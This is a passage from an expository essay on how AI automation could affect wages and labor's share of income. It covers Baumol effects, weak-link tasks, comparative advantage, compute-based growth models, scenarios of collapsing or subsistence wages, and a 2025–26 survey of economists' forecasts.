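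If a machine can do everything a worker does, one machine replaces a fixed number of workers in any job, so the elasticity σ is infinite by definition. Regressions on data about looms and trucks cannot show whether engineers can build such a machine, or at what cost. The old estimates remain the best guide to the effects of machines that still need people. But if AI began to replace workers far more easily than earlier machines did, new estimates made with the same methods might not show it clearly for a decade or more. Karabarbounis and Neiman included only countries with at least 15 years of data, and Chirinko's preferred methods average over long periods to remove short-run noise.

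## Baumol effects and the last human tasks

If machines took over most human work, the few tasks left to people could become more valuable than any work is today. This idea grew out of an article by the Princeton economist William Baumol on why theaters, universities and city governments kept getting more expensive. It is probably the best theoretical reason to expect wages to hold up as AI spreads, but it requires at least one important task that machines can't do.

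### The quartet and the factory

The usual illustration of the Baumol effect is a string quartet, although *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) used a horn quintet. A half-hour quartet takes four players two hours of work in total, and no invention has reduced this.

Suppose musicians and factory workers both earn $20 an hour, and a factory worker makes one lamp an hour. If labor is the only cost, a lamp costs $20, and a performance that takes two hours of musicians' work costs $40, as much as two lamps. Productivity in the factory then grows by 2% a year, and pay grows with it. After 35 years, a factory worker makes two lamps an hour and earns $40, so a lamp still costs $20. Musicians play no faster than before, but they must earn about $40 an hour too, or they would leave for the factory. A performance therefore costs about $80, as much as four lamps, and this rise in relative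 cost is called the Baumol effect.

The musicians' jobs depend on how audiences respond to the higher price. If people buy fewer performances, the activity shrinks. Baumol's examples were fine handmade pottery, which had become a luxury, and large stately houses, which even the wealthy no longer wanted to run. If people instead keep buying performances and lamps in the same proportion, workers have to move from factories to music. If each activity starts with half the workforce, then by the time lamp productivity has risen tenfold, 91% of workers are musicians and economic growth has slowed from 1% a year to about 0.2%.

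William Nordhaus tested the argument in his 2008 article "Baumol's Diseases", using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Prices rose faster in industries with slow productivity growth, as Baumol had predicted. Output in these industries fell relative to others, so customers cut back somewhat. Outside manufacturing, hours and employment tended to grow more slowly where productivity grew fast. The growing weight of the slow industries also reduced overall productivity growth.

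Baumol went further, claiming that the nature of an activity largely determines whether its productivity can keep growing, and he included retailing among the activities where it can't. But *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that productivity in American retailing grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, the same rate as in car manufacturing. So activities that are hard to automate in one generation may become easier to automate in the next.

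### From two sectors to many tasks

The modern version of the argument replaces Baumol's two sectors with many tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter of the 2019 volume on AI, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat total output as a combination of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, rather than how easily capital can replace labor, and they assume it is below 1.

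When σ is 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey divided into stages of equal distance. One slow stage holds down the average however fast the others are. Each task's share of income equals its stage's share of the travel time, so the slowest tasks receive the most income.

Automation and investment then push the labor share in opposite directions. When machines take over another task, the income from it passes from workers to the machines' owners. But when investors build more machines, the automated tasks take less time, and the owners' share shrinks. At a σ of 0.5, if capital per worker stays constant, raising the automated fraction of tasks from 50% to 90% multiplies the ratio of capital income to labor income by 81. If capital per worker also grows 81-fold, the labor share ends up where it started.

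In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, but labor still receives about two thirds of income because the remaining tasks are essential and expensive. This result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress and to be slow enough relative to investment. If automation is too fast, the labor share can fall to zero even though people always have a few tasks left.

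Once machines can do every task, the model of Aghion and colleagues reduces to Y = A·K, as Zeira's does, and growth accelerates without limit as technology improves. When σ is below 1, automating all but a few tasks in production doesn't have this effect.

### From 99% to 100%

A simple example shows how much output depends on the last tasks left to humans. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with ten workers on each, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Machines then take over five of the tasks and do them instantly at no cost. Half the tasks now take no time, so output doubles. The fifty displaced workers move to the other five tasks, which go twice as fast with twenty workers each, so output doubles again, to four times its original level.

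If σ is 1/2 and machines do a fraction β of the tasks for free, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − β)². One factor of 1/(1 − β) comes from the tasks that no longer take time, and the other from the workers who move to the remaining tasks. For any σ below 1, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ).

| Tasks that machines do for free | Output and wages (σ = 0.5) | Output and wages (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
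| 50% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 100 | 27 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 720 |

When machines are free, wages rise as much as output because all income goes to workers. When machines are fast but not free, labor's share of income comes close to 100% but doesn't reach it. For example, if machines do half the tasks and work on each one 20 times as fast as its original ten workers did, labor receives 91% of income and the wage is 3.3 times its original level. If the machines are 200 times as fast, labor receives 99% and the wage is 3.9 times the original.

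These wages depend on displaced workers being able to do the remaining tasks. If machines do half the tasks and the fifty displaced workers can't learn any of the remaining ones, output only doubles. The other fifty workers still earn four times as much as before, while the displaced workers earn nothing. Even in a case this favorable to labor, people whose skills don't carry over could be ruined, as the handloom weavers were.

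When machines take over the last task, β is 1 and the formula divides by zero. No stage of the journey depends on a person, so an extra worker adds nothing, and the wage is zero if machine output is free. If it isn't free, the machine's cost caps the wage, as in the town with robot cooks. The argument therefore supports high wages under nearly complete automation, but it can't be used to predict wages under complete automation, because wages in the first three rows are high only because some stage still depends on a person.

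High wages for the last tasks also give people a reason to automate them, as in Trammell and Korinek's model. Once wages had risen 100-fold, a robot that cost 50 times a worker's original pay would cost half as much as the worker. The Baumol effect can protect workers permanently only if no machine can do the last task for less than a worker, however high wages rise, or if customers reject the machine or the law forbids it.

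### Weak links in American data

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much these remaining tasks, which they call weak links, have held back growth. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and in private business as a whole, and to judge how far each task had been automated in each decade. They combined the answers with official data on output, capital and labor, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3.

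By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. People still received 58% of the income for doing about a fifth of the tasks, as the Baumol argument predicts for an economy with weak links.

Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit came from using these machines for more and more tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost. The tasks still done by people would soon have limited how much better machines could raise output.

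These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation proceeded at half the measured rate, machines would have needed to improve only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people. Evidence on computers supports the case for weak links without relying on a language model's judgment. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, but payments for computers fell from about 4.3% of income around 2000 to 3.0% in recent data. As computing power became abundant, its price fell so far that its owners received a smaller share of income. But this happened while people still had to decide what to do with computers.

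When tasks are weak links, even very large productivity gains in a few of them raise total output only modestly. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, making everything that software does infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited output from all human cognitive work, which they assume receives a third of GDP. Total output would rise by less than a fifth at a σ of 0.3, and by half at 0.5. Their calculation doesn't allow for displaced workers moving to other tasks, which would make the gain larger.

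To project the future, they build a model in which research produces better machines, which then take over more tasks, including some in research. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve at the historical rate for private business. In the other, they improve at the much faster rate of the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Each version has three possible outcomes: people always keep 3% of the tasks, their share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do every task.

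In the slower version, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster version, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model breaks down once nothing in it limits growth.

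The three endings are very different for workers. If people keep 3% of the tasks for good, the labor share eventually rises to 100%, although growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines do everything, the labor share falls to zero. If human tasks dwindle without disappearing, labor keeps about 63% of income in the slower version. Yet in that version the three growth paths look the same for the next 75 years. Economists therefore can't tell from past growth which ending to expect, even though the ending determines whether labor becomes obsolete.

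*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry largely to economists' belief that production bottlenecks, or weak links, seriously constrain growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Someone who expects AI to do every task within ten years could accept this and still predict explosive growth, because they don't expect the bottlenecks to last.

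### Tasks that might stay human

Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades. These include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. Some of the reasons for expecting these tasks to stay human are more durable than others.

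Rewiring a building is hard for machines because it requires moving around an unfamiliar space and working by hand. Evolution improved human vision and dexterity over millions of years but never selected for solving complicated equations, so tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In late 2026, AI is still much better at computer work than at manual work. For now, this makes physical work the most plausible large weak link. If AI did all desk work cheaply while robots remained clumsy, electricians and nurses could become very well paid, at least until displaced office workers retrained for those jobs.

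Building dexterous robots is an engineering problem, and a capable robot would end the protection that physical work now has from automation. Restrepo assumes that computer systems will be able to control whatever machines physical work requires, and treats the energy this takes as part of the cost of compute. Economists who expect physical work to stay human therefore need a reason to think that such robots are impossible or will always be too expensive. The slow progress of robotics so far is a reason to expect a delay in automating this work.

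The law can reserve a task for people even if a machine could do it better. A country might require a human judge to pass sentence or a doctor to sign every diagnosis. If all production needed the reserved task, the law would make that task a weak link, and the people allowed to do it could become very rich. More often, the reserved part of the work would shrink. A doctor who once spent twenty minutes on a scan might sign hundreds of AI reports in a day, so the same law would protect far fewer jobs. As the human step became more expensive, customers would also have more reason to want the rule repealed or to buy from countries without it.

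A more lasting reason is that customers may want a person to do the work. Baumol had already distinguished goods for which labor is only a means, such as air conditioners, from services for which "the labor is itself the end product". Buyers don't care how much labor went into an air conditioner, but a concert audience has come to hear people play. Machines can't remove this preference by doing the same thing more cheaply.

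### The demand for a human being

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas develops this reason into a forecast, which Fortune (2026) reported in April. Imas expects work to move into a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. This sector includes care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. Imas estimates that broad categories of this kind already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

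The forecast relies on how spending changes as people get richer. Diego Comin and two co-authors estimated in 2021 that rising incomes account for more than 75% of the shifts from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much higher for dining out, entertainment and education. Imas argues that if AI makes ordinary goods cheap, everyone will become richer and spend their income more like rich people do now.

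Imas also thinks that demand for human work will be hard to satisfy because people want things that others can't have. In an experiment with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others would be excluded from it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy rather than one of many, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one. This suggests that people regard AI's products as easy to reproduce, even when told that only one copy exists. But the result measures how much buyers value exclusivity in art, which is a poor guide to what they would pay a human nurse or waiter.

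According to Imas, Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making to save money, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. The reversal shows that some customers value service even when they are buying a standard product, but not how many would still pay for a barista if coffee cost a tenth as much at a robot café next door.

Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's similar conjecture that people may remain in demand for childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and oversight of AI. Korinek and Megan Juelfs had discussed such "nostalgic" jobs in 2022. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses and sailboats has gone up and down since motor vehicles and motorboats replaced most of them, but has not approached zero. They conclude that economic theory can't predict what old-fashioned human services will be worth.

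Restrepo replies that more compute could make up for a missing human touch. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI system performed as well as the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. He also doubts that many would deny a sick child better medical care because a machine provided it. In his model, a preference for people means that a machine needs more compute to provide an equally good service. This could make the machine too expensive to use, but it would not make the task impossible to automate.

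This reply is convincing when customers mainly want a result. Parents want their child to recover, and most would accept a machine that made recovery more likely. The reply is much weaker when the person is part of what the customer is buying. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for years, but people still follow tournaments between grandmasters, and more compute wouldn't turn a program into a human champion. Much of the work on Imas's list falls in between. A patient may want both an accurate diagnosis and a sympathetic person to explain it, and a hospital could use a machine for the diagnosis while employing fewer people to explain it.

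The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Imas whether human services could ever be a large part of an economy in which AI could do everything people do. They may not need to be for wages to rise. If output per worker rose 100-fold while the labor share fell from 60% to 10%, the average wage would be about 17 times today's. Even if the labor share fell to 0.6%, the average wage would stay at today's level. The higher wage would buy far more machine-made goods, but no more hours of another person's time, because the price of that time would have risen as much as the wage.

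Imas makes roughly this kind of claim, writing that labor's share of income may well fall but won't shrink to zero. Philip Trammell disputes the reasoning in a comment on the essay. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, but we still spend almost nothing on performers as a share of income because inventors kept creating other things to buy. Trammell argues that billionaires' purchases today are no better a guide to future spending than a rich medieval household's purchases would have been to ours.

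Recorded music illustrates Trammell's point. Baumol noted in 1967 that mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. People still wanted to hear musicians, but one recording could serve millions. AI would speed up the invention of new goods, including many that compete with human company for people's time and money. Imas's evidence on household spending comes from comparing richer and poorer people who choose from the same goods, so it doesn't capture the effect of new ones.

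Even if people kept spending money on human services, there might not be enough work for everyone, just as racing and riding kept only a fraction of horses in work. If customers wanted only the best human singers, coaches and therapists, a few people could earn enormous sums while most found no customers. Care and teaching are more promising because each worker can look after only a few people at a time. They could support most of the population only if enough customers had money to spend and still preferred a person to a much cheaper machine.

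## Wages when machines can do every task

Once machines can do every task, no human-only work remains to keep wages up. Economists who still expect people to earn a good living often cite comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse than others at everything can gain by specializing and trading.

### Comparative advantage and a very large trading partner

Ricardo used this principle to explain trade between countries. A country gains by making the goods for which it gives up the least of other goods (its opportunity cost), even if its trading partner can make everything with less labor. Similarly, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

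In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI that is better than people at everything. In his example, a certain amount of compute can provide $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor provides $200 worth of care. Using the compute for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the compute does engineering and the human keeps seeing patients. Smith adds that pay could rise a lot, since people with average incomes of $10 million would readily spend $2,000 on a doctor's appointment.

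The example works only while compute is too scarce to do both jobs. As data centers multiply, they take on less valuable engineering, until another hour of engineering is worth less than $1,000. Some compute then goes to medicine too, and a doctor who provides a fifth as much care as the compute can charge only a fifth of its rental price.

Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle doesn't require both trading partners to specialize. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and determines their relative price. AI could be the larger partner. Suppose a person can make one meal or one shirt in an hour, a chip can make two meals or ten shirts, and customers want as many meals as shirts. People have the comparative advantage in meals, because a person could make one shirt in the time a meal takes, while a chip could make five.

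With 100 hours of human work and 10 hours of chip time, people make 100 meals and chips make 100 shirts. With 1,000 hours of chip time, the same division of labor would produce 100 meals and 10,000 shirts. Chips therefore make most of the meals as well, and the economy produces 1,750 meals and 1,750 shirts. People still make meals and earn one meal an hour, but their share of income is about 5%. With 10,000 hours of chip time, their hourly wage is the same and their share of income is 0.5%.

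Comparative advantage implies that there can be a job for everyone, but not that the job pays a living wage. Matthew Barnett makes the same objection in his Epoch AI essay on subsistence wages. People gain from trading with AI, but the gain may be too small to buy enough food.

Kulveit objects that an AI system's opportunity cost can be very low because its owner can copy it. A surgeon who spends an hour on paperwork can't operate then, but an AI surgeon's owner can start a second copy to do the paperwork. The opportunity cost is then the price of running another copy, however valuable surgery is. If AI became cheap enough, human wages could fall to one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum and the principle of comparative advantage would still hold.

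Copies need compute, so this objection is weak while compute is scarce. Smith expects it to remain scarce because chip production has its own bottlenecks. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, although energy prices have changed little. In a 2026 repost, Smith stated explicitly that people can count on good jobs only if something limits AI without limiting people, such as a cap on the land and energy that data centers use.

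Without a cap on compute, a shortage of it may not last. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks but has too little compute to do them. Compute earns such high returns that investors build nothing else. Wages fall as compute replaces people in those tasks, then start to rise once the displaced workers have all moved to other tasks. Eventually compute earns no more than other capital.

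### An economy that adds compute and labor

In his chapter, Restrepo assumes that AGI can do any kind of work with enough compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The first assumption makes it possible to automate every task, though automating some may cost too much to be worthwhile. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the world's computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10^54.

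Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, advancing science and maintaining national security, has to expand or become ever more expensive for output to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows, without its price rising forever. He suggests that it might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

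Compute eventually does all the bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, for example, the supply would stay fixed while compute expanded everything else. The price of energy would keep rising and eventually exceed the cost of producing it with compute, however high that cost was. The price of supplementary work doesn't rise without limit, so people alone may continue to do some of it.

Before AGI, compute and labor multiply each other's value, as in the Cobb-Douglas function. Once compute does all the bottleneck work, their contributions add up instead. To take the simplest case, assume that all work is bottleneck work and that one person can do the work of ten chips. A person who takes over a job frees ten chips for other uses, so an extra worker has the same effect as ten extra chips. With constant returns to scale, output is

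Y = A·(Q + 10·L)

If a chip produces $2 worth of goods an hour, it rents for $2 an hour, and a worker who produces as much as 10 chips earns $20. An economy with 1 million workers and 10 million chips produces $40 million an hour, and workers receive half of it. With 1 billion chips, it produces $2.02 billion an hour and workers receive about 1%, but the wage is still $20. As the number of chips grows, the labor share tends to zero and output grows only as fast as compute.

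People earn the most by doing the work that would take the most compute to replace. If replacing a nurse took one chip for keeping records but ten for comforting frightened patients, the nurse would earn more by spending the day with patients. When supplementary work is left entirely to people, they earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, because firms would otherwise automate the work. Such work may provide familiar jobs without pay that keeps rising.

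Better software doesn't necessarily lower the wage. If it halves the number of chips needed for every kind of work, five chips can replace a worker instead of ten, but each chip produces twice as much and rents for twice as many goods, so the wage stays the same. The worker loses only if software improves faster at that worker's job than at others. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, which makes all production more efficient. His equations imply that wages then keep rising, although labor's share of income still tends to zero.

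The path to this state depends on whether compute or algorithms hold automation back. If AI could already do a job but compute is too expensive, firms automate the job gradually as compute gets cheaper. Pay in some occupations falls for a while as workers move to other tasks, but total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for a better algorithm, they automate the job as soon as the algorithm arrives. Someone who earned $100 an hour because no machine could do a crucial task might earn $20 the next day, the hourly cost of the ten chips that can do the same work. Restrepo expects the second path to cause sharp inequality, because people whose tasks AI can't yet do would earn large premiums.

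### A zone without AI

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were in an economy without compute. Suppose wages averaged $30 an hour in the old economy and only $25 after AGI. Somebody could then gather 1,000 typical workers in a zone without AI and have them produce everything the old way. With constant returns to scale, a small copy of the old economy is as productive as the original, so each worker would produce $30 an hour. The organizer could pay them $28 and still make a profit. Competition for workers would push wages back up to at least $30.

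The proof assumes that the zone needs no scarce input except people. A farm worker in the zone might grow 40 loaves' worth of grain an hour on land that rents for 10 loaves, and keep 30. If a data center's owner offers 35 loaves for the same land, the worker can keep only 5. Restrepo acknowledges this limit but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the combined income from labor, land and other scarce inputs would rise, though that would not help a worker who owned no land.

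In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, Fradkin calls the zone "a ridiculous argument". Benzell objects that AI might use up the wood and other materials before people could start producing. He also suggests that investors might stop buying equipment for people because AI offered a better return.

Trammell models how far this shift of capital to robot-only production could lower wages. If equipment receives a third of income in the sector where people work and robots become four times as productive, investors withdraw seven eighths of the workers' equipment and wages fall by half. A zone without AI would not protect these workers, because they would have to pay as much for the use of capital as the robot sector does. Wages can fall less, or rise, if the technology that people use also improves.

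Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) formally respond to Restrepo's chapter in *Discussion*. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than he does. They doubt that output would keep pace with compute if production also needed other inputs, such as rare earth minerals. Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. They also question constant returns in consumption. People buy different things as they get richer, and may have enough of some goods or want others mainly because few people can have them.

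Thompson and colleagues' most important objection is that Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an economy that has no automation. Today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work, so full automation could leave them worse off than they are now, even if they remained better off than people with no machines. Thompson and colleagues cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have fallen where automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

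They also doubt that compute will keep growing as fast as it has. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although chips designed for parallel computing kept improving for longer. Better algorithms could make up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A lasting shortage of compute would delay Restrepo's outcome and strengthen Smith's argument.

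Thompson and colleagues also doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, since spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. This contradicts Restrepo's premise that compute can do everything, but it doesn't mean that growth must depend on labor. The economy can still grow without limit as long as AI does enough of the other work and output can grow without ever more sport.

### A collapse before full automation

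Korinek and Suh's model quantifies the difference between partial and full automation. In the model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another and require different amounts of compute. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises over time. Machines can eventually do every task people can do if human abilities are finite, but some tasks always remain for people if task complexity has no upper limit.

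The table is based on one of their examples, in which machines have ten times the working capacity of all people combined and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.2. The amount of capital stays fixed. Output and the wage both start at 1 in an economy without automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
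| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because of the Baumol effect, then collapse when machines can do about 91% of tasks. The 9% that still require people need fewer workers than are available, so the other workers do automated tasks alongside machines. Those workers are paid only what a machine would cost for the same work. Since any worker could take either kind of job, everyone's pay falls to that level. Tasks that always require people therefore don't guarantee high wages unless there are enough of them to employ everyone.

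The table is consistent with Restrepo's proof, because the final wage is no lower than the wage without automation. But the final wage is about 85% below the peak. A guarantee that wages won't fall below their level in an economy without machines gives little protection to people who already live in a highly automated one.

The size of the collapse depends on Korinek and Suh's assumption that one unit of labor does exactly as much as one unit of capital in every automated task. Trammell argues more generally that economic theory can't determine where wages would settle under full automation. He calls Korinek and Suh's attempt to calculate that level misguided, because changing which parameter they hold constant could produce an arbitrarily different answer.

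The table also leaves out investment, which raises wages and postpones the collapse, so the path of wages depends on how fast firms automate relative to how fast capital accumulates. Korinek and Suh derive the rate of automation above which wages collapse even in an economy where human tasks never run out. With the values they use in their simulations, this threshold is 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Below it, wages keep growing, and they grow fastest at 9%. Both figures are high partly because the model assumes that capital can produce half its own value in output every year.

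In their simulations, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year lets output and wages grow by about 2% a year. If machines become able to do every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth reaches 18% a year. If machines reach that point in five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, when investors have built enough capital to make labor scarce.

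Korinek and Suh find that a government could prevent the collapse in wages by slowing automation. Output would be only slightly lower at first, but it would eventually be a tiny fraction of what full automation would have made possible.

### Land, energy and subsistence wages

Scarce natural resources make wages more likely to fall as automation proceeds. Korinek and Suh add a mineral in fixed supply that receives 10% of income. Even if 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after about 25. The scarce mineral makes each additional machine less productive, so investors eventually stop adding machines while automation continues. This version includes no other technical progress. In a separate version, AI speeds up research and wages rise without limit. Korinek and Suh expect both scarcity and faster research to matter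 but do not combine them in one model.

Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence also starts from scarcity. Soon after AGI arrives, companies might add AI workers much faster than anyone could build the factories and railways those workers need. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would be an enormous project. With factories and railways in short supply, each additional worker, human or artificial, would add less to output. Barnett notes that AGI could also speed up construction and invention, which might keep wages stable or even raise them.

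In the long run, he expects land and energy to become the main limits. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited farmland kept most people's wages near subsistence. When wages fell below that level, the population shrank until they recovered, as Ricardo assumed. AGI would remove this floor, because employers could replace people with AI systems that cost less to run than people need to live on. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy a day. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, an AI worker that used the same amount would cost about 25 cents a day in electricity, plus the cost of its hardware. Demand for land to house and power these systems could also make food more expensive.

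Invention could delay this outcome for a long time, but Barnett argues that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are guesses that allow for the chance that regulation or a preference for human workers will protect wages.

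Land's current share of income suggests that its scarcity would reduce wages slowly. If land always receives 5% of income, as Trammell and Korinek assume, and technology doesn't improve, everything except land would have to grow a millionfold to cut wages in half, which would take twenty years of doubling every year. If compute grew from today's 10^21 operations a second to 10^54 and other capital grew in proportion, wages would fall to about 1/45 of their starting level. Wages could fall much sooner if machines were a poor substitute for land, because land's share of income would then rise.

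These disagreements are largely about the price of compute relative to other goods. If replacing a worker takes ten chips that rent for $2 an hour each, no employer will pay the worker more than $20 an hour. If chip rents fall tenfold, the limit drops to $2. The worker is no poorer if everything else also becomes ten times cheaper. But suppose the worker used to spend $10 of every $20 on food and housing, and those prices stay the same while all others fall tenfold. What an hour's wage used to buy now costs $11, but the worker earns at most $2 an hour.

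Smith expects the value of compute to keep rising, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it. Under constant returns to scale, however, growth also brings enough extra compute to meet the extra demand. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute falls as it becomes more plentiful but settles at a fixed amount of goods. Doubling compute then doubles the output of everything, so the last chip adds as much as the one before it. Trammell makes the same point about electricity. If a kilowatt-hour could do a day's skilled work, it would produce many valuable goods, and power plant owners could charge a lot for it.

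Barnett expects the price of AI labor to fall further in the long run, because each additional system would have less land and energy to work with. Byrnes expects it to fall toward the cost of making and running the hardware, which he thinks could be very low. Trammell and Korinek conclude in the later version of their survey that wages may rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical progress. An economist who adds other scarce inputs to Restrepo's model but accepts the rest of it can therefore still predict wages below subsistence.

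Wages could collapse without making most people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer even then, because they would live on investments and government payments. Whether this happens depends on who owns the compute and whether the owners share the income from it.

### Work too cheap to hire for

All these models assume that an employer will hire anyone whose work is worth more than the wage. In practice, employers also have to find workers, instruct them and check what they do. If a person's work is worth $2 an hour but supervising it costs $3, the employer loses money even if the person works for nothing.

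Kulveit argues that such frictions could make even very cheap human labor unemployable, although comparative advantage implies that everyone has something to offer. Five-year-olds, for example, can do a few useful things, but apart from rare jobs such as acting, employers would have little use for them even if the law allowed them to work. Adults could end up in the same position if AI systems worked much faster than people and exchanged information in forms that people couldn't read. Keeping a person involved would then slow everything else down, so the market price of that person's work would effectively be zero.

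## What economists forecast when told to assume very capable AI

Economists might leave full automation out of their models because they doubt that machines will become capable enough, or because they doubt that such machines would change the economy very much. Asking economists to assume that the machines exist and forecast their effects can separate these doubts. Karger and colleagues did this in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

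Karger and colleagues' final sample consisted of 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. Most of the economists study AI, growth or technological change. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average, and only about one in forty of the experts invited ended up in the sample. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the group they had invited, but economists willing to spend a day on such forecasts may still differ from other economists.

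### Three levels of AI progress

The survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could match human professionals' reliability at the same cost or less. Respondents were to consider what AI could do, whether or not anybody used it.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
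| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | AI laboratories with human assistants quickly improve existing technologies | AI compresses years of research into months or days |
| Robots | Robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do this in any American home as fast as most people | Robots do housework and fix plumbing in any home, faster than most people |
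| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. The AI experts gave 62%, the public 59% and the superforecasters 55%. On average, economists were about as skeptical about the technology as people who work on it.

No single column describes AI in December 2026 well. The questionnaire cites METR's estimate that in August 2025, the longest software tasks AI could usually complete were ones that took a person a little over two hours. AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which puts them around or beyond the slow scenario's 2030 marker four years early. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the slow scenario's description of research is already out of date. Robots are much further behind. If progress stays this uneven until 2030, AI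 could match the rapid scenario in some kinds of research and the slow one in housework.

### The economists' forecasts for 2050

Respondents first forecast the American economy using their own expectations about AI, then did so again assuming each scenario. The table gives median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the annual average over the preceding five years, and the labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

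| | GDP growth | Labor force participation | Wealth held by the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, own expectations | 2.5% | 58.3% | 75% |
| Economists, rapid progress | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters, rapid progress | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public, rapid progress | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

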